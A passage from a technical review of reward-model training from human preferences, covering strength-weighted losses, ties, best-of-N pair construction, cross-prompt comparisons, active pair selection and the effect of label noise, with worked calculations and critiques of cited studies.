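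The five labellers were a mix of undergraduates and freelancers experienced in such work. They said that giving an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than making a plain comparison, but the researchers did not report timing them.

The researchers trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, then compared each model's margins with the amounts on held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on the amounts. However, only that model was trained on the scale used in the test. It could have reduced its error just by learning that most amounts are small, without learning which improvements people value most. Rescaling the other model's margins first would have made the comparison fairer.

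The researchers also argued that the Bradley-Terry model must be wrong because the amounts did not follow a logistic distribution. This evidence doesn't count against the model, which only makes an assumption about how judgements of the same pair vary and doesn't restrict how margins are spread across different pairs.

The labels themselves have several weaknesses:

- Annotators stated amounts without paying them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly, but that research concerned other goods.
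- Each training item had one annotator, and annotators agreed only about 67% of the time on a small check set.
- Some annotators gave amounts of money, while others valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The dataset pools both.
- The method divides each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on the same scale. An annotator who happened to receive more important pairs would have their amounts shrunk.

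### What training on amounts achieved

For training, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the DPO loss with a squared error. With $w$ for the stated amount, their version, called CDPO, minimises

$$L_{\text{CDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - w\right)^2\right]$$

Ordinary DPO always gains something from a wider margin. CDPO stops at the stated amount, which leaves more room for other pairs.

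Their first experiment is the most direct test of the theorem because it forces a trade-off. Two models differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred overall. Training could adjust only the mix of the two models. Over 401 trials, CDPO favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials (12%), so rankings alone were usually enough even in this test. The researchers piloted several versions of the labelling procedure and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference between the methods.

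In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the preferences. CDPO learned from the exact difference between two answers' scores, while DPO learned only which answer scored higher. CDPO's mean reward was 50% higher than DPO's, as scored by the same reward model. This shows how much knowing the size of a preference can help when the labels contain no error, but no human annotator could give such labels.

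The third experiment used the human amounts to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the results were much less clear.

| Held-out measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
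| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO did better on pairs that annotators valued highly and worse on style. But both models were close to chance on the unweighted measure. The two style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so there may have been very few style pairs. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the difference in win rate is about ten prompts (computed here), although Whitfill and Slocum describe it as almost 55% more battles won. The results also depended heavily on $\beta$. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly. Together, the experiments make a good case that knowing the size of a preference helps when that size is accurate, but a much weaker case that the amounts used here were accurate enough.

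### Two ways to use preference strength

Most teams that record size use strength labels instead of money. These can enter the Bradley-Terry loss in two simple ways. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's margin between the chosen and rejected response, and let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, subtracts $m$ inside the logistic function. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplies the whole loss by it:

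$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The gradient shows how hard each loss pushes the model to widen its margin on a given pair (computed here).

| Model's current margin | Label | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right by a lot) | Much better | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 (right by a little) | Much better | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
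| −1 (wrong by a little) | Slightly better | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −3 (wrong by a lot) | Much better | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The margin loss keeps widening the gap between the two responses' rewards after the model ranks them correctly, until the gap is comfortably larger than $m$. The size of its gradient with respect to that gap can never exceed 1, so a serious mistake on a "much better" pair counts for little more than a small mistake on a "slightly better" one. The scaled loss has a gradient that shrinks sooner once the order is right and is up to three times as large when the order is wrong. It has the same effect as including every "much better" pair three times.

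Scaling the loss also changes what the model learns when annotators disagree. Suppose that in a group of similar pairs, two annotators find the brief answer slightly better and one finds the detailed answer much better. The plain loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(2/1)$, or 0.69, in favour of the brief answer. The scaled loss is lowest at $\log(3/2)$, or 0.41, in favour of the detailed one (computed here). This is the kind of trade-off that Whitfill and Slocum want, based on a rough measure of importance. But if everyone prefers the same answer, both losses keep falling as the margin grows, whether the label is "slightly better" or "much better". The scaled loss therefore gives priority to correcting mistakes on strong preferences, but it does not teach the model how large the gap should be.

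Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss also helps because it gives less weight to pairs of close answers, where annotators probably make more mistakes.

### Ratings against comparisons on the same answers

Annotators rated and compared the same answers in the NVIDIA data, so Wang and colleagues could test regression against Bradley-Terry training on matched prompts. They trained each version from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and evaluated it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer.

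| Training method | Starting from the Llama model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The researchers concluded that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if the loss is scaled by preference strength, and that using both works best. The best model first learned to predict ratings and then trained on comparisons with the scaled loss. Finally, extrapolating the change in weights between those two stages raised its score to 94.1.

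These differences are too small to support strong conclusions. On 2,985 pairs, a score of about 93% has a standard error of roughly half a point, even if every pair counts equally (computed here). The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which results to report. For each method, they tried three learning rates and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. They then tested the three checkpoints with the lowest validation loss, as well as the last one, and reported the highest score. This inflates the scores somewhat for every method, and more so for methods whose checkpoints vary more.

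RewardBench also tests only whether a reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Learning exactly how much better one answer is than another would improve a model's RewardBench result only if it also improved how the model orders answers.

The two datasets did not match exactly. The regression models could learn from all the rated answers, while the comparison data excluded ties and pairs on which annotators disagreed widely. A model trained on both therefore had more labels as well as more kinds of label. A further experiment suggests that the comparisons did add information that the ratings lacked. When Wang and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons for the second stage, the model scored 92.9, no better than with regression alone. With the annotators' own comparisons, it scored 93.7.

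The order of the two stages also mattered. Training with scaled Bradley-Terry first and regression second gave 92.2, below regression alone. Helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4, but Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range, and those of the best model ran from about −33 to 3 on RewardBench. Regression would therefore have had to start by undoing the scale the model had learned. A regression score of 4 means a perfectly helpful answer, so a team using the finished reward model can discard everything below a chosen level, which Bradley-Terry scores do not allow.

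The scaled loss's advantage over the margin loss was inconsistent in later work. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two NVIDIA datasets. The scaled loss did better in five of six cases on RewardBench but in only two of six on RM-Bench, another test of reward models. Averaged over all twelve results, the scaled loss scored 69.4% and the margin loss 69.1% (computed here). These mixed results support testing both losses before choosing one.

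### Learning from ties

A third way to use strength is to turn each label into a probability. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, code a label as a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and minimise

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -z \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-z)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the margin of the first answer over the second. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = z$, so each label has a specific target margin. A tie is coded as 0.5, as in *RENEW*, which gives a target of 0. "Slightly better" is coded as 0.75, which gives a target of about 1.1. Unlike the scaled loss, this loss trains the model to keep some margins small.

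The method assumes that, for any pair, the mean of $z$ equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. If it does, graded labels lead to the same expected loss as two-way choices but with less noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. A two-way label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also record a tie, scored 0.5, they might choose 1 with probability 0.6 and a tie with probability 0.4. The mean is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06 (computed here). Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels never increase Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise, and so give an equal or tighter bound on the error on new data.

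It is doubtful that real labels meet this assumption. Annotators who choose "slightly better" are describing the answers, and few will be estimating how many people would agree. Liu and colleagues suggest defining "slightly better" in the guidelines to mean that 75% of people would prefer the answer. But the number is hard to pin down. They used 80% in their own experiment, and the general-reader summary in the conference version of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives 60%. The approach also does not solve the problem of the spelling mistake and the medical error, because it defines strength as agreement.

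Their experiments used a 27-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This model gave the probability that one answer was better than the other, and the researchers drew labels from that probability at different levels of detail, so the assumption held by design. They then trained two small models, with five runs for each kind of label. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

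| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, with ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie option. Finer labels helped mainly with unfamiliar material. On new pairs from the training dataset, moving from two-level labels to exact probabilities raised accuracy by less than a point.

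A second experiment kept the total at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. As ties rose from none to 75%, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 75% and 78% for Llama and between 82% and 85% for Gemma. Both models failed when every pair was a tie, because a model can satisfy all the labels by giving every answer the same score. Ties had a larger effect on confidence. Without ties, Gemma's cross-entropy loss against the true probabilities was 6.48, which requires very confident mistakes. With a quarter of the pairs tied, it fell to 0.60. Ties were about as useful as decisive pairs for learning order, and far more useful for keeping score margins from growing too large.

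This suggests that dropping ties wastes information, though the result depends on what a tie means. In the simulation, a tie indicated that the two answers were close in quality. In the NVIDIA data, an average of zero could also come from annotators who disagreed. Coding such a pair as 0.5 would be correct if the disagreement reflected a real division of opinion, but misleading if it came from careless work.

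### Letting the data set the thresholds

The margin, scaled and soft losses all require someone to decide in advance how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues estimate this from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. For a scale from "much worse" to "much better" with a tie in the middle, six thresholds divide the possible margins into seven segments, one for each label. The model learns the thresholds along with the scores. With $\zeta_k$ and $\zeta_{k+1}$ for the lower and upper threshold of a positive label $k$, its probability is

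$$P(\text{label } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta)$$

The highest label has an infinite upper threshold. Suppose the other thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. At a margin of 1, the predicted probabilities are 24% for "slightly better", 26% for "better", 12% for "much better", 20% for a tie and 18% for a preference for the other answer (computed here). The model can therefore learn from every label, including ties, without anyone assigning it a number. Because the thresholds are the same for all prompts, the method also puts gaps on different prompts on a common scale, provided that annotators use the labels consistently.

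Liu and colleagues rejected the Rao-Kupper model, an older model of ties, because it needs an extra setting, $\lambda$, and handles only three levels. It is the simplest case of this approach, with one threshold on each side of zero ($\lambda = e^{\zeta_1}$). Learning the thresholds resolves both objections.

The version with mirror-image thresholds had the best average score in seven of the twelve settings and scored below at least one of the simpler losses in the other five. Over all twelve, it scored about two points higher than the margin and scaled losses and four points higher than soft labels (computed here), which is a useful improvement.

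The model predicted preference strength moderately well. On 448 test pairs, it gave the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. (The 85% in the paper's text comes from validation data.) The best of the ordinary reward models with thresholds fitted after training got 16.1% exactly right and 48.7% within one level. This was a weak baseline. If the test labels had the same distribution as the full NVIDIA dataset, always answering "equal" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time (computed here).

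On RewardBench, the method also reduced the number of errors from 433 with plain Bradley-Terry to 282, and the average margin in favour of the wrong answer from 3.83 to 0.50. Smaller margins on errors help in reinforcement learning, because a policy will exploit an answer that the reward model wrongly scores very high. But a model whose margins are smaller everywhere will also have smaller margins on its errors, so the fall in the number of errors is clearer evidence of improvement.

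### When to collect both formats

Ratings and comparisons can also contribute to a single set of scores. SCoRa, a model from *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026), does this by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. The outcome of a comparison depends on the difference between two items' scores, $\theta_b - \theta_c$, and a rating depends on the difference between one item's score and the neutral level, $\theta_a - \theta_0$. The model estimates $\theta_0$ together with the scores, which puts both kinds of label on the same scale.

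Two properties of this model matter when labels come from many people. Raising an item's rating never lowers its estimated score relative to the neutral level. And when the scales have fixed limits, the effect of any single label on the scores is bounded, which reduces the harm a careless annotator can do.

Ratings and comparisons have different strengths, so it can make sense to collect both. A rating is quick because it requires reading only one item, but the best items tend to get similar scores near the top of the scale. Comparisons take more effort but can separate those items. Fageot and colleagues found that, on a fixed budget, a mixture gave more accurate scores than either format alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the system chose which items to compare based on what it had already learned. Ratings then identify the promising items, and comparisons decide between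 them.

Choosing the best of many sampled answers meets the first condition, but training a reward model often doesn't, because the model must also recognise poor answers. A team that buys all its comparisons in one batch doesn't meet the second condition. The results also come from synthetic data and depend on the assumption that ratings and comparisons measure the same underlying quality. If people apply different criteria in the two formats, as some of the evidence from Bansal and colleagues suggests, the combined score will mix two different judgements.

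## Which answers should be compared with which?

Some pairs of answers teach a reward model very little, whoever labels them. If two answers to the egg question differ by one comma, annotators will choose almost at random. If one is correct and the other is gibberish, everyone will choose the correct one, but the reward model would probably have ranked that pair correctly without the label.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a formula that covers both cases. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the information that comparisons give about a reward model's parameters $\theta$ is (leaving out a weight for each prompt)

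$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\; g\,g^{\top}\big], \qquad g = \nabla_\theta r(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_2)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. The vector $g$ is close to zero when the model processes both answers in almost the same way, so the pair that differs by a comma provides almost no information. The pair with the gibberish is also uninformative, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. This factor is 0.25 when opinion is evenly split and 0.012 at a margin of 4.4, so it takes about 21 labels at that margin to match one label on an even pair with the same $g$ (computed here). By this formula, the most informative pairs contain two answers that are about equally good but very different, such as a curt correct answer and a friendly one with a small slip.

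The drawback of evenly matched pairs is that many of their labels will be wrong. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculated how often annotators would pick the better of two random answers from one model if quality followed a normal distribution. Annotators would be right 67.5% of the time when the difference in quality has a standard deviation of 1, 77.8% when it is 2, and 84.3% when it is 3.2. (The paper reports these figures for the standard deviation of single answers' quality, but its formula gives them for the standard deviation of the difference.) Doubling the spread in answer quality would raise accuracy as much as doubling annotators' ability to tell answers apart.

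The formula from *PILAF* applies to large numbers of labels, where errors in both directions average out. With few labels the errors may not average out, and they won't if annotators settle close calls by an irrelevant habit, such as choosing whichever answer comes first. A team therefore has reason to want both close pairs and wide ones, but most methods for choosing pairs favour one or the other.

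### Taking the best of N answers

A common way to produce wide pairs is to sample $N$ answers to a prompt, have a judge pick the best as the chosen response, and take the rejected response from the rest, either at random or by picking the worst. With $N=2$ this is an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the scores that a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such pairs.

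The mathematics is simplest if the rejected response is a fresh sample instead of one of the original $N$. Let $P_{\text{base}}$ be the distribution the answers come from and $P_{\text{BoN}}$ the distribution of the winners. A pair with $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected then occurs with probability $P_{\text{BoN}}(y)\,P_{\text{base}}(y')$, and the reverse with probability $P_{\text{BoN}}(y')\,P_{\text{base}}(y)$. The logarithm of the ratio between these two is a score for $y$ minus a score for $y'$, exactly as the Bradley-Terry model requires. With unlimited data, the learned reward is therefore

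$$r^*(x,y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

An answer gets a high score if it is more common among the winners than among the samples. These scores rank the answers correctly, but their size depends on how the team built the pairs. Let $F$ be the share of sampled answers that are no better than an answer $y$. If each possible answer is rare, $y$ is $N F^{N-1}$ times as common among the winners as among the samples. The margin between the answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles is then $(N-1)\ln(0.9/0.5)$. The table, computed for this report, shows how this margin and the mix of pairs change with $N$.

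| $N$ | Margin, 90th over 50th percentile | How often a median answer wins, relative to how often it is sampled | Pairs with both answers in the middle third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 1 | 11% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 1/2 | 6.2% |
| 8 | 4.11 | 1/16 | 1.3% |
| 16 | 8.82 | 1/2,048 | 0.05% |

The margin is seven times as large at $N=8$ as at $N=2$, although the answers and the judge's opinion of them are the same. It also depends only on percentiles, so a dangerous medical error and a clumsy phrase would produce the same margin if they separated answers at the same two percentiles. Margins learned from best-of-$N$ pairs are therefore a poor measure of preference strength.

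In practice the rejected response usually comes from the same $N$ samples as the chosen one, so the chosen one is always better and no label contradicts another. The loss then keeps falling as the margins grow, and only the limits of the reward model stop the margins from growing further. For models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned margins approach those of the simpler case as $N$ grows, exponentially fast if the rejected response is the worst of the $N$ and more slowly if it is a random one.

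Wider margins make the correct order easier to learn, because the estimated scores can be further off before two answers change places. The last column of the table shows the drawback. At a large $N$, nearly every pair contains one of the very best answers, so the reward model sees few direct comparisons between middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with connectivity, $\lambda$, which is low when two reward models could agree closely on the training pairs and still differ on the test pairs. In their bound on accuracy, the error term is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$, so a larger $N$ reduces the error term through $N^2$ but also increases it by lowering $\lambda$. They describe $\lambda$ as exponentially small in $N$, but their upper bound on $\lambda$ includes a part that doesn't shrink, so $\lambda$ could decline more slowly. They did find that it fell with $N$ on real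 data.

### Choosing N and the source of the answers

Because of this trade-off, a team short of labels should choose a large $N$, while a team with plentiful labels should choose a small one and use the saved computation for more pairs. A team that can influence where its answers come from should also try to get many samples that fall between the answers it most needs to tell apart.

To test the rule about $N$, Pukdee and colleagues used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with an existing reward model as the judge. With few pairs, a larger $N$ gave higher accuracy. 2,048 pairs at $N=16$ did as well as 8,192 pairs at $N=2$, but required twice as many generated answers. With many pairs, a small $N$ matched a large one but never beat it, whereas in a synthetic test with only 16 possible answers, $N=2$ had beaten $N=8$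 by up to 10 points. The researchers suggest that connectivity matters less on real data because the test pairs don't cover all answers evenly. Pairing the best answer with the worst was better than pairing it with a random one when data were scarce, and about equal otherwise.

The rule for scarce labels counts each finished pair as one label, which understates the work if people do the judging. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the best of $N$ answers with a knockout tournament takes at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. The tournament takes $N-1$ comparisons, since every answer but one has to lose. The 2,048 pairs at $N=16$ would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the alternative that performed equally well (computed here). A team that collected all of those comparisons could also train on them instead of keeping one pair per prompt. A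 large $N$ saves human effort only if an annotator can spot the best answer at a glance, which is plausible for images but not for sixteen long answers.

The same formula gives the rule for where answers should come from. Suppose that 50% of samples are no better than the worse of two answers, and 90% are no better than the better one. At $N=4$ the margin is 1.76. If the team changes the mix so that only 30% of samples are no better than the worse answer, and the 90% figure stays the same, more samples lie between the two answers and the margin rises to 3.30 (computed here). Changing the mix lets the team choose which margins to widen, whereas raising $N$ widens all of them.

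The researchers tested it by making answers from one band of quality more or less common, then training on 512 pairs at $N=4$.

- On safety prompts, accuracy improved most with more low-scoring answers and fell substantially with more high-scoring ones. This fits the prediction that mediocre but harmless answers help a model separate harmful answers from acceptable ones.
- On school mathematics problems, extra top-scoring answers lowered accuracy, while removing some answers from the middle of the range raised it.
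- On general prompts, accuracy fell when the samples clustered in parts of the middle and upper range, and rose when they were more spread out.

The safety result is the best evidence for the rule. The mathematics result fits the rule, but only when we know that the model's typical answers already scored about as high as the correct answers in the test. A team that didn't know this could easily have removed some answers from the wrong score range.

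### Comparing answers to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry loss does not require both answers to respond to the same prompt. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) asked people and GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two answers did better at its own task. In one example, the first answer lists four fruits, as requested, while the second responds to a request for beach activities with advice to wear sunscreen and not litter. The annotator prefers the list of fruits because the advice names no beach activities.

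The researchers also had ordinary comparisons of the same answers, each against another answer to the same prompt. When both answers in a cross-prompt comparison had won their ordinary comparison, or both had lost, annotators picked one of them 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, annotators failed to prefer the winner in 48% of cases. The researchers found this surprising, but an answer can win an ordinary comparison simply because its rival was terrible. Unlike ordinary comparisons, comparisons across prompts show how good the winner was.

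Comparisons across prompts can even show which of two improvements is larger. In the earlier example of a medical error and a spelling mistake, if annotators rank the correct medical answer above the well-spelled answer, and the misspelled answer above the dangerous one, then the medical improvement must be larger, because both spelling answers fall between the two medical answers. Whitfill and Slocum proved that comparisons within prompts cannot show this. But the inference holds only if annotators apply the same scale of value to every prompt, and they may not do so when asked which answer is better for its own task.

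Sun and colleagues make a different argument for mixing prompts. Answers to different prompts vary more in quality than answers to the same one, so annotators should make fewer mistakes when comparing them. For example, if mixing raised the variance of the difference in quality from 2 to 4, the share of correct labels would rise from 72.5% to 77.8% on their figures. One objection is that the reward model might only learn which prompts tend to get good answers, which wouldn't help it choose between answers to one prompt.

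Their experiments provide evidence against this objection. They trained reward models on 40,000 simulated labels and used each one to pick the best of 500 answers to the same prompt, a task where knowing that a prompt is easy doesn't help. Mixing prompts gave better results across six language models and two datasets. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality. When they paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, training within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, while mixing prompts worked well. Mixing made little difference when they paired the best of the ten with the worst. Randomly sampled pairs had quality gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so the problem is probably common in practice.

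However, the annotator in these experiments was itself a reward model, which can compare any two answers equally easily, while people may find it harder to compare answers to different prompts. In the joint-preference study by Bansal and colleagues, when the prompts differed, agreement between people fell from 69% to 62% on summaries of Reddit posts and from 70.1% to 68.8% on general requests. Bansal and colleagues also warn against pairing very dissimilar prompts, such as a request for a fried rice recipe and one for help stealing a neighbour's wifi, because an annotator who prefers the recipe may be judging the request instead of the answer.

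DPO needs a small change before it can use these labels, because the term that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels. The modified method uses the joint probability of the prompt and answer instead of the probability of the answer given the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way on both kinds of comparison had win rates 5.2 points higher than with DPO on summaries and 3.3 points higher on general requests. It also had about twice as much preference data, but that does not explain most of the gain on summaries, which was still 4.2 points with equal amounts. GPT-3.5-Turbo both supplied the training labels and judged the results, which may have favoured methods that fit its biases.

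### Building hard pairs

A team can also construct pairs in which it already knows which answer is worse. The simplest way, which needs no judge, is to pair a large model's answer with a small model's and assume that the large model's is better. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ActiveUltraFeedback* with Qwen 3 models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. They found that it worked well only for DPO, not for training reward models. A likely reason is that such pairs are too easy, because a reward model can get them right by favouring the more polished answer, whether or not it is correct or relevant.

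The Nemotron-Cascade pairs described earlier reverse the usual pattern, because the worse answer comes from the stronger model, which was given a slightly altered prompt. The more polished answer is the wrong choice, so a reward model is penalised for relying on polish and rewarded for checking the answer against the prompt. But the label is an assumption, and it will be wrong whenever the stronger model's answer happens to suit the original prompt better. The pairs also teach the reward model about only one kind of fault, straying from the question, and may do little to help it detect others, such as false claims or bad reasoning.

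Where a program can check the answers, a team can build hard pairs without that assumption. For their mathematics test, Pukdee and colleagues paired a correct solution with the incorrect one that an existing reward model scored highest. The reward model often scored incorrect solutions above correct ones, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the correct solution scored at least two points higher. This kept the test consistent with the reward model but removed the pairs it had misranked. A team that wants to correct a reward model's mistakes should keep those pairs for training.

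### Letting a model choose the pairs

Active selection uses a model's current predictions to decide which pairs are worth labelling. Researchers disagree about which pairs to choose. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. Melikidze and colleagues instead look for pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 30 open models each answer every prompt. A group of small networks predicts how good each answer is, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. One of the selection methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair of answers with the largest plausible gap in quality, given that uncertainty. An AI judge compares the two answers, and the networks learn from the result before the next batch. Melikidze and colleagues report results as good as or better than those of earlier methods with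 as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. The method saves only on labels, since the models still write 30 answers for every two that the judge compares.

The pipeline collects only one comparison per prompt, from an AI judge, and such judges are unreliable on close pairs. A correct label on a wide pair may well be more useful than a doubtful one on a close pair. This could explain why wide gaps succeeded even though close pairs carry the most information in the formula from *PILAF*.

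Feng and colleagues apply their theory by changing how they sample answers. Half of the pairs are ordinary samples from the current policy. In the other half, one answer comes from a version of the policy moved further from the reference model, and the other from a version moved back towards it. This increases the computation for sampling by half but requires no extra labels. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method reached the final reward of the other methods with about 40% less training and labelling. The annotator was a reward model whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry model by design, so the test could not show how human error would affect the method.

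In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, however, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that random selection did about as well as active selection on win rate, with judges ranging from a small classifier to GPT-5. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current policy writes the answers and a judge labels them during training. Their active method first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy. It took 20.2 times as long per cycle as random selection.

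Active selection did help in one unstable setting. When Oh and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, random selection lowered its scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, the scores changed by less than half a point. The standard deviations for random selection were 14 to 16 points, which suggests that only a few runs collapsed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger base models.

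The two studies probably disagree in part because they selected from different kinds of answers. Answers from thirty models of very different sizes often differ widely, which gives a selection method more to work with. A single policy's answers to one prompt are more alike, so selecting carefully among them helps less. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active method, so their results do not rule out gains from other active methods.

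Active selection can also choose the annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, describes methods that choose the answer pair and the annotator together, so that a question about drug doses, for example, could go to someone with medical training. It also points out that many selection rules depend on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep networks. Even if a method has a strong theoretical guarantee, a team may therefore still need to compare it with random selection before relying on it.

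## How much label error can a reward model tolerate, and does filtering help?

Pairs of answers that are close in quality are the most informative for a reward model, but annotators also mislabel them most often. The harm depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many. Random errors shrink the differences between the reward model's scores but preserve their order, while errors concentrated on one kind of answer can change the order.

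### Random errors shrink the margins

Suppose that a share $p$ of careful annotators would prefer the first answer, and that every label has the same chance $e$ of coming out the wrong way round. A label can then favour the first answer because the annotator preferred it and the label is right, or because the annotator preferred the second answer and the label is wrong. The observed share $q$ is

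$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. As long as $e$ is below 50%, $q$ lies on the same side of one half as $p$, so the better answer still wins most of its comparisons, but less decisively. With 30% errors, a true preference of 90% appears as 66% in the labels, and the Bradley-Terry margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66. The table gives further values, all computed here.

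| True preference | True margin | Observed, 10% errors | Margin | Observed, 30% errors | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% | 1.52 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89.2% | 2.11 | 69.6% | 0.83 |

Strong preferences shrink the most, because the observed share can never exceed $1-e$. With 30% errors, the margin can't exceed 0.85, and preferences of 90% and 99% look almost the same. This shrinkage doesn't harm best-of-$n$ sampling, but in the earlier example of training with a KL penalty at $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces the better answer 66% of the time instead of 90%. A team could lower $\beta$ to compensate, but that multiplies every margin by the same factor, so it can't restore the difference between a strong preference and a very strong one.

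The shrunken margins also no longer add up. If 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead of C by 4.39, the sum of the two margins. After 30% random errors, the observed margins are 0.66 for A over B, 0.66 for B over C and 0.82 for A over C (computed here). The first two now sum to about 1.3 instead of 0.82, so the reward model can only fit the three margins approximately.

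Label noise also increases the number of labels a team needs. If 30% of labels are wrong, estimating the true margin as well as with error-free labels takes about six times as many labels for an evenly matched pair, and about 16 times as many for a pair in which one response is preferred 90% of the time (computed here). An error rate that matters little in a large dataset can therefore be a serious problem in a small one.

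### Errors that follow the content can reverse the order

The formula assumes that $e$ is the same for every pair. Suppose annotators mislabel 60% of the pairs in which a false answer sounds more confident than the true one, and 5% of all other pairs. If careful annotators would prefer the true answer in the first group 90% of the time, the share of labels favouring it there is $0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.9$, or 42%. The reward model then learns a margin of 0.32 in favour of the false answer, and more labels of the same kind make that estimate more precise without correcting it. If such pairs make up a tenth of the dataset, the overall error rate is 10.5%, about a third of the rate that left the order intact when the errors were random (computed here).

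The order can also reverse when most labels are right. For example, 70% of careful annotators might prefer the shorter of two answers. Hurried annotators might pick the longer one in 40% of the cases where they would have preferred the shorter if they had taken care, and never make the opposite mistake. Only 28% of their labels would then be wrong, but the shorter answer would win just 42% of the comparisons.

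Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, split the training loss by whether the label is correct. If $\rho(x)$ is the chance that example $x$ has a wrong label, the expected loss is $1-\rho(x)$ times the loss against the true label plus $\rho(x)$ times the loss against a wrong one. Where $\rho(x)$ is high, training mostly fits the error. They expect $\rho(x)$ to vary in preference data because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. Confusion alone would only push the observed share towards 50%, because reversing the preference requires errors that lean the same way. Some of the disagreement may also not be error, since people can want different things from an answer.

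### An experiment with flipped labels

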